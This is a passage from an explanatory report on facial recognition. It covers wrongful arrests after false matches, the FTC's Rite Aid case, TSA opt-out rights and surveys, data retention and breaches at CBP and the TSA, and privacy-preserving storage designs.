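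In late March 2026 Judge Miranda Du let Killinger add the city as a defendant. She gave Jager qualified immunity for the arrest. Qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. Killinger can still pursue Jager for excessive force, malicious prosecution and fabricating evidence. The complaint accuses Jager of writing that Killinger had "produced conflicting" identification when every document gave the same name.

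Under US law, Killinger can hold the city of Reno liable only if he shows that a policy, a custom or a lack of training caused its officer to break the law. He has asked the court to make Reno hand over unredacted records on 168 people whom its police cited or took away after face recognition matches at the Peppermill. *Wrongly Arrested Peppermill Casino Guest Seeks Names of 168 Others* (Conneller, 2026) reports that the city objects on privacy grounds and says that only 16 of the incidents came before Killinger's arrest. The other 152 can't show what the city knew in September 2023, though they may show that the custom continued. Most of the 168 matches were probably right, but if one in 20 was wrong, there would be about eight more people like Killinger. Court records alone might not reveal them, because an innocent person could have accepted a citation to avoid jail.

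In September the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, took up Killinger's cause, Burt reported. By October the city's liability depended on police training, according to Burt's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026). Jager's statement that he would decide differently now helps Killinger because it links the lack of training to the arrest. The city could reply that an officer needs no special training to look at a union card. The court had not settled the question by mid-October.

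### What went wrong at Rite Aid

The best-documented failure of a private watchlist happened at Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, brought a case against it in December 2023. According to the complaint, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. Its watchlist held tens of thousands of people, and the software produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers, searched them, told them to leave, accused them in front of friends or family, and called the police. In one shop they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

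The FTC blamed Rite Aid's management more than its algorithm. The company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, let staff add blurred stills from security cameras and phones to the watchlist, trained staff poorly, and did not track how often alerts were wrong. In one five-day period, a single entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle, though one person could have been in only a few of them. A rule suspending any entry that set off alerts in distant cities on the same day would have caught this. False alerts were also more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones.

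The FTC's order barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. After that, the company would have to test any such system it used, tell people when it added them to a list, and shut the system down if it could not control the risks. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had run only a pilot in a limited number of shops and had ended it more than three years earlier.

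Casinos have some advantages over Rite Aid, because their surveillance staff compare faces for a living and their photos of self-excluded gamblers are good. But their pictures of suspected cheats can be as poor as Rite Aid's stills. A mistake can also have worse consequences, because casino guards may detain someone they believe is barred. Casinos that share watchlist entries could also repeat Rite Aid's error of sending one bad photo to many sites.

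Schools resemble Rite Aid more closely, since the receptionist or teacher who gets the alert has other work to do and little practice at comparing faces. Many American schools also have a police officer on site. In October 2025, armed police handcuffed a pupil near Baltimore after a gun detector, rather than a face recognition system, mistook his bag of crisps for a weapon. Security staff had already reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal had not realised this and passed it on. A school that adds human review to its face matching would need to make sure the reviewer's decision reaches everyone who saw the alert.

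### How many wrongful arrests

In April 2026, when the ACLU of Maryland publicised Kimberlee Williams's case, Yu and Wessler of the ACLU published the most recent full count of people whom US police had wrongly arrested after false face recognition matches. They listed 14 people, most of them Black, although Killinger and Williams are white. The list does not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2024, so at least 15 cases are now public.

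Other counts are lower. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) gives at least nine as of March 2026, presumably because it uses stricter criteria or an older list. The ACLU knew of seven in April 2024, but part of the rise since then comes from the late discovery of older cases, such as Williams's 2021 arrest, which was added to the list five years later.

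More people have probably been wrongly matched than is known, because people can't report an error if they never learn that software picked them out. Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics* mentions a New York man who spent a month in detention in 2022 before his case collapsed. New York's police deny making any false arrests based on face matches. Nobody can calculate an error rate, because police do not publish how many arrests begin with a match.

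Killinger's case is unusual on the list because a venue's own system picked him out while he was there. In most of the others, police used a picture from a crime scene to search for a name. These searches can do even more damage because they can implicate someone who has never been near the scene. *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) is a suit by Robert Dillon, a Florida man who lived more than 300 miles from a McDonald's where someone had tried to lure a child. Software matched him to the suspect, and police arrested him at home in August 2024. He spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get bail.

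US marshals arrested Angela Lipps of Tennessee at gunpoint in July 2025 after a facial recognition mistake linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She was in custody until Christmas Eve and lost her home, her car and her dog because she could not pay her bills. She is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million.

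### The Kentucky ruling

Vizcay Osorio's case shows most clearly so far how a court views an arrest based on a match alone. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent check. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He also denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage. Meredith saw good reason to think no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

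Kilmer may still win despite the ruling, because a US judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit generally assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Other courts also don't have to follow a decision by a single trial judge. Du did give Jager immunity for arresting Killinger, perhaps because he had compared the photos himself and could say that he relied on more than the software. If so, an officer who arrests someone at a casino based on the software alone may be liable, but one who also glances at the photos and agrees with the match may not be, even though his glance adds little independent evidence.

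### Whether treating a match as a lead is enough

Police and suppliers defend the technology by saying that a match is only a lead, which officers must confirm before arresting anyone. Florence's police had this rule, according to Osorio's suit. A federal template for police policies also warns that a result is neither a positive identification nor grounds for arrest, according to Biometric Update's *Nevada facial recognition project draws scrutiny over privacy, police oversight*. On this view, the officer who skipped the investigation is at fault in each case.

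The cases support part of this. Yu and Wessler describe several arrests in which police ignored evidence that did not depend on the suspect's face. The table also includes Lipps's case, based on TechSpot's account.

| Person and year of arrest | Where police were investigating | What pointed to somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, 2019 | Woodbridge, New Jersey | DNA and fingerprint tests whose results police did not wait for |
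| Michael Oliver, 2019 | Detroit | Tattoos covering both his arms |
| Kimberlee Williams, 2021 | Maryland | Social media posts that placed her in Oklahoma |
| Porcha Woodruff, 2023 | Detroit | She was eight months pregnant |
| Trevis Williams, 2025 | New York City | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |
| Angela Lipps, 2025 | Fargo, North Dakota | Bank records that placed her over 1,200 miles away |

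But the rule fails when the confirmation depends on the same resemblance. At least seven of the wrongful arrests followed a photo line-up, in which a witness is asked to pick the culprit from several pictures. The software had chosen the innocent person because they looked like the suspect, and the other people in the line-up looked less like the suspect, so an honest witness would tend to pick the wrong person. Dillon's warrant rested on a false match and a line-up of this kind, according to the *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach First Amended Complaint* (2026). Wessler (2024) argues in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that such extra steps can make the problem of unreliable matches worse.

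A better rule would require evidence unrelated to the person's appearance. Detroit adopted part of this when it settled with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2020. Its officers may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a match and a line-up, and Indiana has passed a similar law. Casino guards could follow this principle more easily than detectives, because the person is standing in front of them. They could check the visitor's licence and player's card, and let him go if these name someone other than the person on the list. Some barred gamblers with borrowed documents would get back in, but that seems better than handcuffing innocent customers.

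### Why airports are different

At an airport, the usual mistake is failing to match a traveller with her own photo. An officer then checks her passport, which usually takes about a minute. Killinger's licence would have solved the problem at a checkpoint, but at the Peppermill it made him a suspect. The difference is that a failed match only leaves a traveller's identity unconfirmed, while a false watchlist alert attributes someone else's misconduct to her. Airport officers also have a routine for rejected travellers because they deal with them every day.

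In the airport audit described earlier, border officers sent 23,000 travellers to secondary inspection, about 26 a day, and nearly all of them were travelling on their own documents. Secondary inspection can involve questioning, and a long one could make someone miss a connecting flight. There seem to be no public figures on how long these travellers waited or how many missed a flight, and no well-documented case of an airport face mismatch that led to a wrongful arrest.

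A person correctly identified at an airport could still face the consequences of a mistake made elsewhere. Kimberlee Williams learned of the warrants against her when she accompanied her daughter on a food delivery to a military base and guards at the entrance ran a routine identity check. The guards identified her correctly, but the warrants were wrong. If she had arrived at an airport instead, a border officer checking the same records would have found the same warrants, however well the airport's cameras worked.

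## Whether people can refuse a scan

Refusing the scan would avoid any risk of a false match, but how easily a person can refuse depends on the place. A traveller at a US security checkpoint can decline the photo and still fly. A foreign visitor who declines at a European border can't enter, and a casino customer usually has to stay outside to avoid the cameras.

### Declining the photo at a US checkpoint

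Under TSA policy, travellers may decline the photo and have an officer compare their face with their identity document by eye. The agency promises that this takes no longer and that they keep their place in the queue. Miller (2026), in *You don't have to let TSA scan your face*, told readers in late November that they could almost certainly opt out without major repercussions.

Travellers who want to refuse have to say so quickly, because putting an ID into a CAT-2 unit also switches on the camera. It is safest to tell the officer while handing over the ID, and to stand to one side of the lens. The TSA relies mainly on signs near the desk to tell travellers they can refuse.

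Under the Biden administration, the Department of Homeland Security said that non-citizens without an accepted ID had to undergo face matching or be turned away, in a statement quoted by The Post Millennial.

### The Algorithmic Justice League's survey

The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group founded by Joy Buolamwini of *Gender Shades*, has published the most detailed account of how the policy works. *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) analyses 420 responses about trips through 91 airports between March 2024 and early June 2025. The group recruited respondents through its website, social media and newsletters. It received 864 responses but excluded those about earlier trips, border checks or boarding gates.

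| What respondents reported | Number | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| An officer asked for their consent | 4 | 420 |
| They saw a sign about opting out | 187 | 420 |
| They received clear information about the programme | 109 | 420 |
| They asked to opt out | 237 | 411 who answered |
| They succeeded in opting out | 195 | 237 who asked |
| Officers treated them badly | 130 | 192 who described their treatment |

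Some respondents had no trouble opting out. At the Las Vegas airport in March 2025, one said she would like to opt out, and the officer replied, "That's fine, you just have to tell me." Another traveller there that month waited about ten minutes while an officer closed her lane and studied the documents. The officer then suggested allowing the photo next time. Elsewhere, officers called one respondent stupid and told another that the scan had become mandatory on 1 January. Others heard that the TSA would put them on a list or that officers would call the police. Of the four people whom officers did ask for permission, one said no, and the officer then photographed their child, although the TSA says it does not photograph anyone under 18.

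Timing was a common complaint. Eighty-two people said the camera had scanned them before they could object, and 29 said officers told them it was too late. Ten noticed that the camera pointed at the queue, so it could capture their faces in other people's photos even if they opted out.

### What a self-selected sample can show

These accounts are good evidence that some officers break the TSA's policy, since even a few honest respondents would be enough to establish that. US senator Jeff Merkley had a similar experience in 2023, when an officer at Reagan National Airport wrongly told him that declining would cause significant delays, according to Biometric Update's *Lawmakers target TSA facial recognition expansion*.

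The survey can't show how often this happens. The 420 responses cover well under one in a million of the screenings in those 15 months. People who follow a campaign against airport face scans are also unusual travellers, and more than half of the respondents had asked to opt out. Someone whom an officer has insulted is probably much more likely to fill in a form than someone who walked through without incident. The effect of this is

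odds among respondents = odds among all travellers × k

where k is how many times more likely people with the experience are to respond. Suppose officers are rude to five of every 100 people who decline, and those five are each 20 times more likely to respond. The odds rise from 5 to 95 to about 100 to 95, so 51 percent of the responses would describe rudeness.

The finding on verbal notice is harder to attribute to differences in who responded. Only four of 420 respondents said that an officer had asked them. If officers had asked half of all travellers, those travellers would have to have been about 100 times less likely to respond than the others. The true share could be several percent, but officers evidently did not ask routinely, which fits the TSA's reliance on signs.

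The bias in reports about signs could go in either direction. Respondents who already knew about the issue may have looked for a sign more carefully than most people do, but respondents who found none may have had more reason to complain.

Others have since made the results sound stronger than they are. The Institute for Ethics in AI's press release *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) applied the figure for bad treatment to everyone who opted out, though the figure covers only the 192 people who chose to describe their treatment. Van der Velde notes that the traveller-rights guide that miscounted the CAT-2 airports also credited the Department of Homeland Security with the 1 percent figure for verbal notice.

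### The oversight board and the TSA's answer

The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reached a similar conclusion about notice without using the survey. In a May 2025 report, they found that signs and officers' instructions often did not make the choice clear and that travellers might feel pressure to comply. They wrote that travellers must have "a meaningful opportunity" to opt out, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of Congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*. They recommended keeping the programme voluntary but did not call for a halt. The findings are those of the staff because the board had no quorum after President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members that January.

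The TSA's main response on notice is a 2020 privacy assessment, in which it acknowledged that passengers might not know it was photographing them but considered the problem solved because they have to pose for the camera and there are signs beside it. The first reason is weak, since a person can see a camera without knowing that she may refuse the scan. The second depends on the signs, which one respondent in San Francisco described as a single letter-size sheet, readable only from directly in front of the scanner. Biometric Update reported that it was unclear whether the agency's leaders had accepted the staff's findings.

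Travellers who want to know more have to search for the information. Buolamwini and colleagues followed the directions for Touchless ID to a government web page that listed 48 privacy assessments, and the relevant one was 40th.

Complaints are a poor measure of the problem because the TSA's complaint form had no category for face recognition and most airports did not yet have the cameras. The TSA identified only 97 complaints about face recognition between May 2023 and February 2024, although it receives about 2,000 reports a day on all subjects.

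### People who cannot refuse

At US borders, the December 2025 rule lets only US citizens ask for a manual passport check instead of a photo, so two people boarding the same flight can have different rights. A non-citizen who refuses a photo on arrival risks being found inadmissible.

The European Union has a stricter rule for short-stay visitors. Border guards must refuse them entry if they will not give the biometrics that the Entry/Exit System requires. The system does not cover EU citizens or people with EU residence permits. A visitor may still get through without a scan when guards switch the system off to clear a queue, but she can't ask them to.

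A scheme designed to be voluntary can also enrol people who have not agreed. In India, passengers complained in early 2024 that staff at terminal entrances had photographed them and signed them up for Digi Yatra without explaining what the photo was for. The app's main privacy safeguard, letting passengers decide when to share their details, does not help people who don't know they have joined.

### Casino notices

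Casinos commonly post a notice that face recognition cameras are in use and treat anyone who enters as having accepted this. They argue that nobody has to gamble and that a private business can set conditions of entry, such as a dress code.

Privacy regulators doubt that walking past a sign into a casino amounts to consent. The European consent rules that caused problems for schools also require people to agree by a clear act. Entering a casino does not clearly show agreement, because people who never noticed the sign would walk in too. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised in 2020 that entering a marked area under video surveillance does not in itself count as consent. Customers may also come within range of the camera before they are close enough to read the sign.

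The same guidelines discuss a hotel that uses face recognition to greet important guests who have agreed to it. The board considered this unlawful unless all the other guests had also agreed, because the system must scan everyone to find the guests it is meant to greet. A casino that uses face recognition to look for high-rollers, or for gamblers who have excluded themselves, also scans its other customers.

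A casino could not easily let visitors refuse a scan, because barred gamblers would refuse. A sign announcing the scans is more accurately called a notice, which still has some value because it lets people stay away. That value shrinks as more venues install the cameras, and it is small for someone who has come to a casino resort for a wedding or a concert.

### Opt-in or opt-out

The TSA's ordinary checkpoint camera is opt-out, meaning it scans everyone who does not object. Touchless ID is opt-in, meaning it scans only people who have agreed. The oversight board's staff were still more worried about Touchless ID, because its gallery search would be easier to adapt for surveillance.

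Supporters of opt-out can cite the small number of people who object, but that number is hard to interpret because it doesn't separate travellers who don't mind the scan from those who don't know they can refuse. Public figures on how many travellers decline are also scarce. Of the 174 survey respondents who did not ask to opt out, 83 did not know that they could, 48 said the camera had scanned them first, and 35 were uncomfortable about asking. Only eight gave none of these reasons. The proportions would be different among ordinary travellers, many of whom probably don't mind the camera.

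Asking travellers whether they accept a scan takes a little time. If the question added three seconds to the 23-second average in the government's tests, a desk would handle about 138 travellers an hour instead of 157. Officers could avoid most of the delay by asking while travellers get out their documents. Travellers who refused would not slow the queue much, because a manual check takes about 20 seconds.

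Security is a harder problem for both systems, because an impostor who knows the policy can decline the photo and try to fool the officer instead. Suppose 100 impostors try to get through and half of them decline. If the software catches every impostor it photographs and officers miss 14 percent, as in the Australian passport study, seven would get through, compared with 14 without cameras and none if the photo were compulsory. The TSA could have officers look more closely at everyone who declines, but this would penalise honest travellers for using a right that the agency says carries no penalty.

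### The Traveler Privacy Protection Act

Travellers' right to decline a face scan at the checkpoint rests on TSA policy, which the agency could change. Merkley's office claimed in a summary quoted by The Record that the TSA planned to "eventually make it mandatory". The agency's 2018 plan was to make face recognition the default way to check travellers, which could still allow people to refuse.

In 2023, Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced a bill that would have banned the TSA from using face recognition without explicit permission from Congress. It died in committee. Their 2025 version would allow the technology, but only to verify passengers' identities at checkpoints. According to The Lobby News' *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* (2025), the TSA would have to notify passengers before each use and get their "affirmative express consent".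 Scans would in effect become opt-in, because silence would no longer count as agreement. The TSA also could not treat passengers worse for refusing, according to EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA's Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025). EPIC, a privacy group, and the ACLU both support the bill.

The Senate Commerce Committee was due to consider the bill on 30 July 2025 but pulled it that morning. *Airport Alert* (2025), from the airport executives' association AAAE, described a broad coalition of aviation groups and technology providers that had asked for a delay. The industry argued that the bill would slow travel and put security at risk, according to HSToday's *Airline Industry Lobbies Against Bill That Would Restrict TSA Use*. The argument about speed is doubtful for CAT-2, which seems to be no faster than a manual check. The claim would be stronger if the bill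 slowed the faster gallery lanes, but travellers already opt in to those.

Bloomberg Government's *Airport Face-Scan Opt-Out Stalls After Travel Industry Pushback* (2025) reports that Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, said some members had questions. Biometric Update's *Clash over TSA biometric expansion heats up as privacy bill derailed* reports that unnamed Republicans alleged the TSA itself had worked to stop the bill.

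Some privacy campaigners objected for the opposite reason. *Senate postpones hearing on TSA facial recognition and ID verification* (2025), published by Papers, Please!, a website that opposes identity checks on travellers, warned that the revised bill would authorise the TSA to verify passengers' identities and photograph everyone who arrives without an approved document. A law that limits face scans could therefore give the agency clearer authority to carry them out.

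Congress had not halted the TSA's programme by the end of August 2026, according to The BL:UF's *TSA's Face Scan Is Optional*. LegiScan's *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill as pending in committee, with no action since the Senate referred it there on 8 May 2025. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

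## How long face data is kept and who else can use it

A face check can leave behind the photo, the template, and a record that a named person was in a particular place at a particular time. Airports, schools and casinos usually explain what they do with the photo but say less about the record, which is often kept much longer.

A photo is the most versatile of the three because people can recognise it and any supplier's software can search for it. A template is useful mainly to someone who runs the same supplier's software. The record may not contain a face, and may just be an entry in a school register or the time a passenger boarded.

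CBP discards a US citizen's photo within 12 hours, but its published terms let it keep the record of her border crossing for 15 years. An official who looks her up can still see when she left the country and when she returned.

Face identification adds little to the record of who passed through an airport, because airlines already listed their passengers by name. It adds much more in places where people's movements used to go unrecorded. A gambler who pays in cash leaves no record of his visit unless a camera identifies him, and a corridor camera can log a pupil's movements between lessons, which school registers never covered.

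### Retention periods

The TSA says that a CAT-2 unit deletes the photo once the check is over, except in limited tests. Touchless ID keeps face data longer, deleting it within 24 hours of the scheduled departure, because the system must have the passenger's template ready before she arrives.

The BL:UF reports that the US Department of Homeland Security may keep a non-citizen's face data for up to 75 years, while the department, as summarised by Biometric Update, says it often stores these images for up to 14 days. The longer figure probably describes the copy in the department's central biometric database, and the shorter one the copy that CBP keeps for matching. The central database covered more than 250 million people by 2020, and the department shares it with the Departments of Justice and Defense.

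| System | Face data | Record of the trip or visit |
|---|---|---|
| US checkpoint, CAT-2 | Seconds, except in tests | Usually until seven days after the trip |
| US checkpoint, Touchless ID | Up to 24 hours after scheduled departure | Usually until seven days after the trip |
| US border, citizens | Up to 12 hours | 15 years |
| US border, foreign visitors | Up to 75 years | 75 years |
| European Entry/Exit System | Three years after the last exit, or five if no exit is on record | The same |
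| Schools in England | Until the pupil leaves or stops using the system | Depends on the school |
| Gaming venues that follow the New South Wales code | Deleted at once if the visitor matches nobody on the list | None for visitors who match nobody |

The retention period also determines how much a thief could take in one raid:

photos on file = photos taken per day × days kept

A system that takes 100,000 photos a day and deletes each after 20 seconds holds about 23 at any moment. It would hold 50,000 if it kept photos for 12 hours, 1.4 million if it kept them for 14 days, and eventually about 2.7 billion if it kept them for 75 years. Prompt deletion therefore limits how many photos a security breach can expose, provided nobody has already copied them.

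### The 2019 breach

In 2018 and 2019, someone copied face data from a CBP test of whether cameras could photograph people in moving cars at the Anzalduas border crossing in Texas. CBP's contractor, Unisys, had hired a smaller company, Perceptics, to install the cameras. DHS OIG's *Review of CBP’s Major Cybersecurity Incident during a 2019 Biometric Pilot* (2020) describes the incident.

Perceptics staff made at least three visits between August 2018 and January 2019 with permission to do maintenance, such as replacing lenses. Without CBP's knowledge, they also plugged an unencrypted hard drive into the computer behind the cameras, copied about 184,000 image files and took them to the company's office in Tennessee. According to the investigation by Unisys, they wanted the images to improve the system's performance.

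By mid-May 2019 a hacker had broken into Perceptics' network and demanded 20 bitcoin. The company didn't pay, and the hacker published more than 9,000 files on the dark web, which ordinary search engines do not cover. CBP found 19 of the traveller photos among those files. It estimated that the stolen set contained about 100,000 different images.

The contract required the companies to report such an incident within an hour. Unisys did not tell CBP at once, and CBP learned of the breach from a news article about a week after Perceptics had told Unisys. CBP then suspended Perceptics from federal contracts but lifted the suspension less than four months later.

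CBP accepted the inspector general's three recommendations but disputed the finding that it had failed to protect the data, according to Roll Call's *Privacy of biometric data in DHS hands in doubt, inspector general says*. CBP blamed "a subcontractor who disregarded the terms of their contract". The subcontractor, Perceptics, did break the rules, but CBP had relied on people following them. Perceptics staff had completed the required privacy training, and at least one broke rules they had signed. The computer the images were copied from had an open USB port, and the images were unencrypted. CBP disabled the ports after the breach, and doing so earlier would have stopped this copying.

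The photos were not linked to names, and CBP's privacy office rated the risk to travellers as low. That seems fair for most travellers, although someone with face recognition software and a collection of named photos could identify some of them. The investigation also found about 105,000 licence plate images that Perceptics had obtained with permission in earlier projects and kept beyond CBP's one-year limit. CBP evidently had no way of knowing whether the company obeyed the limit.

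### The 2026 audits

Twelve senators asked the same inspector general in November 2024 to examine the TSA's face recognition. DHS OIG (2025) replied in January that it had passed the letter to its programme offices for consideration. It published a summary of its audit in September 2026, and the TSA kept installing the cameras in the meantime.

Sophia Cope and Gabrielle Ladun of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, report in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding* (2026) that the summary of the inspector general's audit (OIG-26-27) describes a "significant weakness" in how TSA's face identification technology protects passengers' data. The detailed findings are classified.

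A supplier of the checkpoint equipment could extract images of travellers' passports and driving licences without the TSA's knowledge, according to *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access* (Kimery, 2026). *TSA Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, says that the TSA deleted routine passenger photos promptly, but that a contractor could copy document images during repairs and the TSA could not confirm that the contractor had erased them.

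Perceptics exploited much the same weakness seven years earlier, when maintenance work also gave it access to images it did not need. No public evidence shows that anyone misused the access this time. If someone did, the harm could be greater than in 2019, because a licence shows a name, date of birth and address beside the face. Even if the TSA deletes the live photo as promised, this risk remains, because the promise does not cover the picture of the document.

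The TSA says it is "committed to protecting traveler privacy", but Cope and Ladun argue that the audit shows it has fallen short. As long as the findings stay classified, outsiders can't check whether the agency has fixed the problem.

A separate audit, published around the start of October, found weak controls over access to the TSA's computer systems. An attacker could use the flaws to break into networks and reach sensitive information, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *TSA’s weak IT access controls increased likelihood of ‘catastrophic damage,’ watchdog finds*. The audit was not specifically about face data, but Kimery (2026), in *DHS audit exposes TSA access control failures amid biometric expansion*, points out that the agency is expanding its use of biometrics at the same time.

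Routine reviews might have found such problems earlier. According to EPIC, the oversight board's staff reported in 2025 that the department's chief privacy officer had not done a required compliance review of the TSA's face recognition. The TSA had also not published a schedule for future reviews. The staff recommended regular independent audits that the public could read.

### How an identity check could become surveillance

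Campaigners worry about theft of face data, but many worry more about what its owners may decide to do with it, even if no one is misusing it today. They argue that cameras are the most expensive and visible part of a surveillance system, and that once an airport or school has installed them for one purpose, using them for another may require only new software.

The system then needs a gallery. Governments already have one in their passport and visa photos, and schools have one in their pupil photos.

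Searching a gallery also takes little computing power. At 2 kilobytes per template, the templates of 250 million people would take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one large server. Comparing a new face with all of them takes about 128 billion multiplications, which such a server can do in a few seconds. Police once needed a team of officers to follow someone through a city. Because a face search costs almost nothing, an agency has little reason to save it for serious cases.

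Accuracy is a bigger constraint than cost. If the false match rate is one in 10 million and the system follows the usual formula, a search of 250 million people will return about 25 wrong matches. Even at one in a billion, about 22 percent of searches for someone not on file would return a stranger. These errors make it harder to track everyone automatically, but police could still visit people who were wrongly matched.

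The last step is a decision to use the system for something new. This is the weakest part of the argument because it predicts what officials will choose to do. The Washington Times reports that the oversight board found the TSA's system largely immune to abuse at present, but also thought the TSA may be leaving an important tool unused by limiting how it uses face recognition. Pressure to expand the system can therefore come even from the board that oversees it.

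The ACLU has tried to find out how much of this pressure the TSA already faces. It sought government records of any requests from agencies such as the US Marshals for help in locating or identifying people, and of any requests for help in designing systems to share biometric information. The ACLU's request does not show that these practices exist, but the records it seeks would show whether they do.

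### Reuse that has already happened

Immigration enforcement is the clearest example of a face identification system being reused for another purpose. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media reported, citing leaked emails, that US immigration officers were identifying people in the field with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. The app's face search ran on the system CBP ordinarily uses when travellers enter or leave the country. According to a Homeland Security document the site published that November, people could not decline to be scanned, and the government would keep photos taken with the app for 15 years, even those of US citizens. CBP deletes photos of citizens taken at the border within 12 hours.

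The New York Times reported in December 2025 that the TSA was also giving immigration officials the names of upcoming passengers several times a week so that they could look for people to deport. No camera was involved, but the lists were useful because they showed where a named person would be and when. Deleting a passenger's photo therefore does not remove every risk.

Police can also get information directly from a venue, as Reno police did from the Peppermill casino. The casino had a reason to keep barred people out, but many customers probably did not expect its cameras to lead to criminal cases. European lawmakers designed the Entry/Exit System to let police search it when they investigate terrorism and other serious crimes.

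Operators may also be tempted to use face data for marketing, which is a smaller but more routine problem. The New South Wales clubs that reportedly looked for big spenders are one example. CLEAR, a private company that sells faster access to US checkpoints, has a privacy policy that allows it to share personal data with partners for advertising, according to The BL:UF. This doesn't show that CLEAR shares customers' face data, but travellers may not realise that its commercial terms are quite unlike the TSA's.

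Long retention gives these uses more time to develop. In 2020 the department proposed collecting biometrics, including DNA, from more applicants for immigration benefits, a plan that went well beyond airports. Saira Hussain of the EFF told Roll Call that keeping such data for years raised the risk of government misuse and theft. Andrea Flores of the ACLU said the collection would make it easier to "surveil and target our communities". The department replied that biometrics would help it detect impostors and fraud, and acknowledged that it could not put a price on every security risk.

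### Limits that have held

Some limits have worked, even when there was a sympathetic reason to break them. In July 2026 a woman said that another passenger had stolen her laptop at a checkpoint in Houston. She asked the TSA to identify the suspect, who appeared on surveillance video and had just passed the identity desk, but staff said they had no record that could do so. TSA spokesman Eric Guthier said the agency had never intended the information for law enforcement, according to ABC13 Houston's *TSA says it doesn't store traveler information after security ID checks at airports* (2026).

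The airline presumably had the suspect's name, but nothing connected it to the face on the video. If the TSA had kept its photos, an officer could probably have matched them in minutes. The victim's frustration is understandable, and cases like hers are the most likely argument for keeping photos longer. But photos kept to catch a laptop thief would also be available for any other search.

CBP's air programme also did better than its Texas trial. After the breach, security staff examined equipment at four airports and a test site. Full forensic examinations at three of the five sites found no traveller biometrics on the devices, but staff identified possible weaknesses at the airports.

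The Houston limit held because the data no longer existed. Rules against using stored data are easier to undo, since an agency can change its policy or make an exception. Such rules are stronger when an outside body sets them, as with the New York education department's condition that kept pupils off Lockport's watchlist. New South Wales also bans venues from using face data for marketing, but that rule is weaker because breaking it is not an offence.

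### Storage that prevents searches

Engineers can also design a system so that its operator has no face data to search. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) compared such designs in *Opinion 11/2024* (2024), which covers airports and airlines that want to speed passengers through security, bag drop, boarding and lounges. It does not cover passport control. The board considered four ways of storing passengers' face templates, and assumed that only passengers who had agreed would take part.

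| Where the template is | Who can unlock it | Comparison | Can it comply with EU data protection law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passenger's own device | The passenger | One-to-one | Yes |
| A central database at the airport | The passenger only | One-to-one | Yes |
| A central database at the airport | The airport operator | One-to-many | No |
| The cloud | The airline or its cloud provider | One-to-many | No |

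In the simplest design, the passenger enrols once and her phone stores the template, with a digital signature so that nobody can swap in another face. At the gate, the phone sends the template to the reader, a camera photographs her, and the software compares the two. The system then deletes the photo and its copy of the template, so a thief would have to steal templates one phone at a time.

The other acceptable design keeps encrypted templates in a central database but gives each passenger the only key to hers, perhaps as a code on her phone. When she presents the code, the system unlocks that one template and compares it with her face. Anyone who stole the database could not read it. The airport also could not search for her face among the others, because it can't read the templates of people who have not presented their codes.

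The board objected to the other two designs because they would let the operator access many people's readable templates. According to Balajawahar (2024), it was concerned that a company might start to identify and track passengers beyond the original purpose, or that an intruder might steal a template and impersonate its owner. Even with an acceptable design, an airport must be able to show that nothing less intrusive would achieve the same aim as effectively, according to the EDPB. The board also thought that airports should not use biometrics to confirm a passenger's identity where the law does not require an identity check, Passenger Terminal Today reports.

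The safer designs are slower because each passenger has to present a phone or code. They also fail when a phone's battery runs out, so the airport still needs a staffed desk. However, impostors are less likely to succeed than in a gallery search. The passenger still has to trust the airport's software to delete the unlocked template, because she can't check.

The government holds the Touchless ID gallery and can search it, so the system resembles the designs that the board rejected, although EU law does not apply to it. Digi Yatra falls in between, because passengers' credentials stay on their phones but the airport could search its copies until it deletes them.

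Casinos can't use these designs for watchlists, because a barred gambler won't carry a template that identifies him. Ontario's encrypted list is the nearest equivalent, though the casinos still have to scan every customer. The passenger design would work for school lunches, with each pupil carrying a template on a card and looking at a camera by the till, but the pupil could pay with the card without a face scan.

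## What the law allows

A system that searches every visitor's face against a list is illegal in a Portland shop, legal in a New York arena that posts a sign, and required in many South Australian pubs. Depending on the place, an operator may have to show that people agreed to the scan, that no less intrusive method would have worked, or only that it posted a notice.

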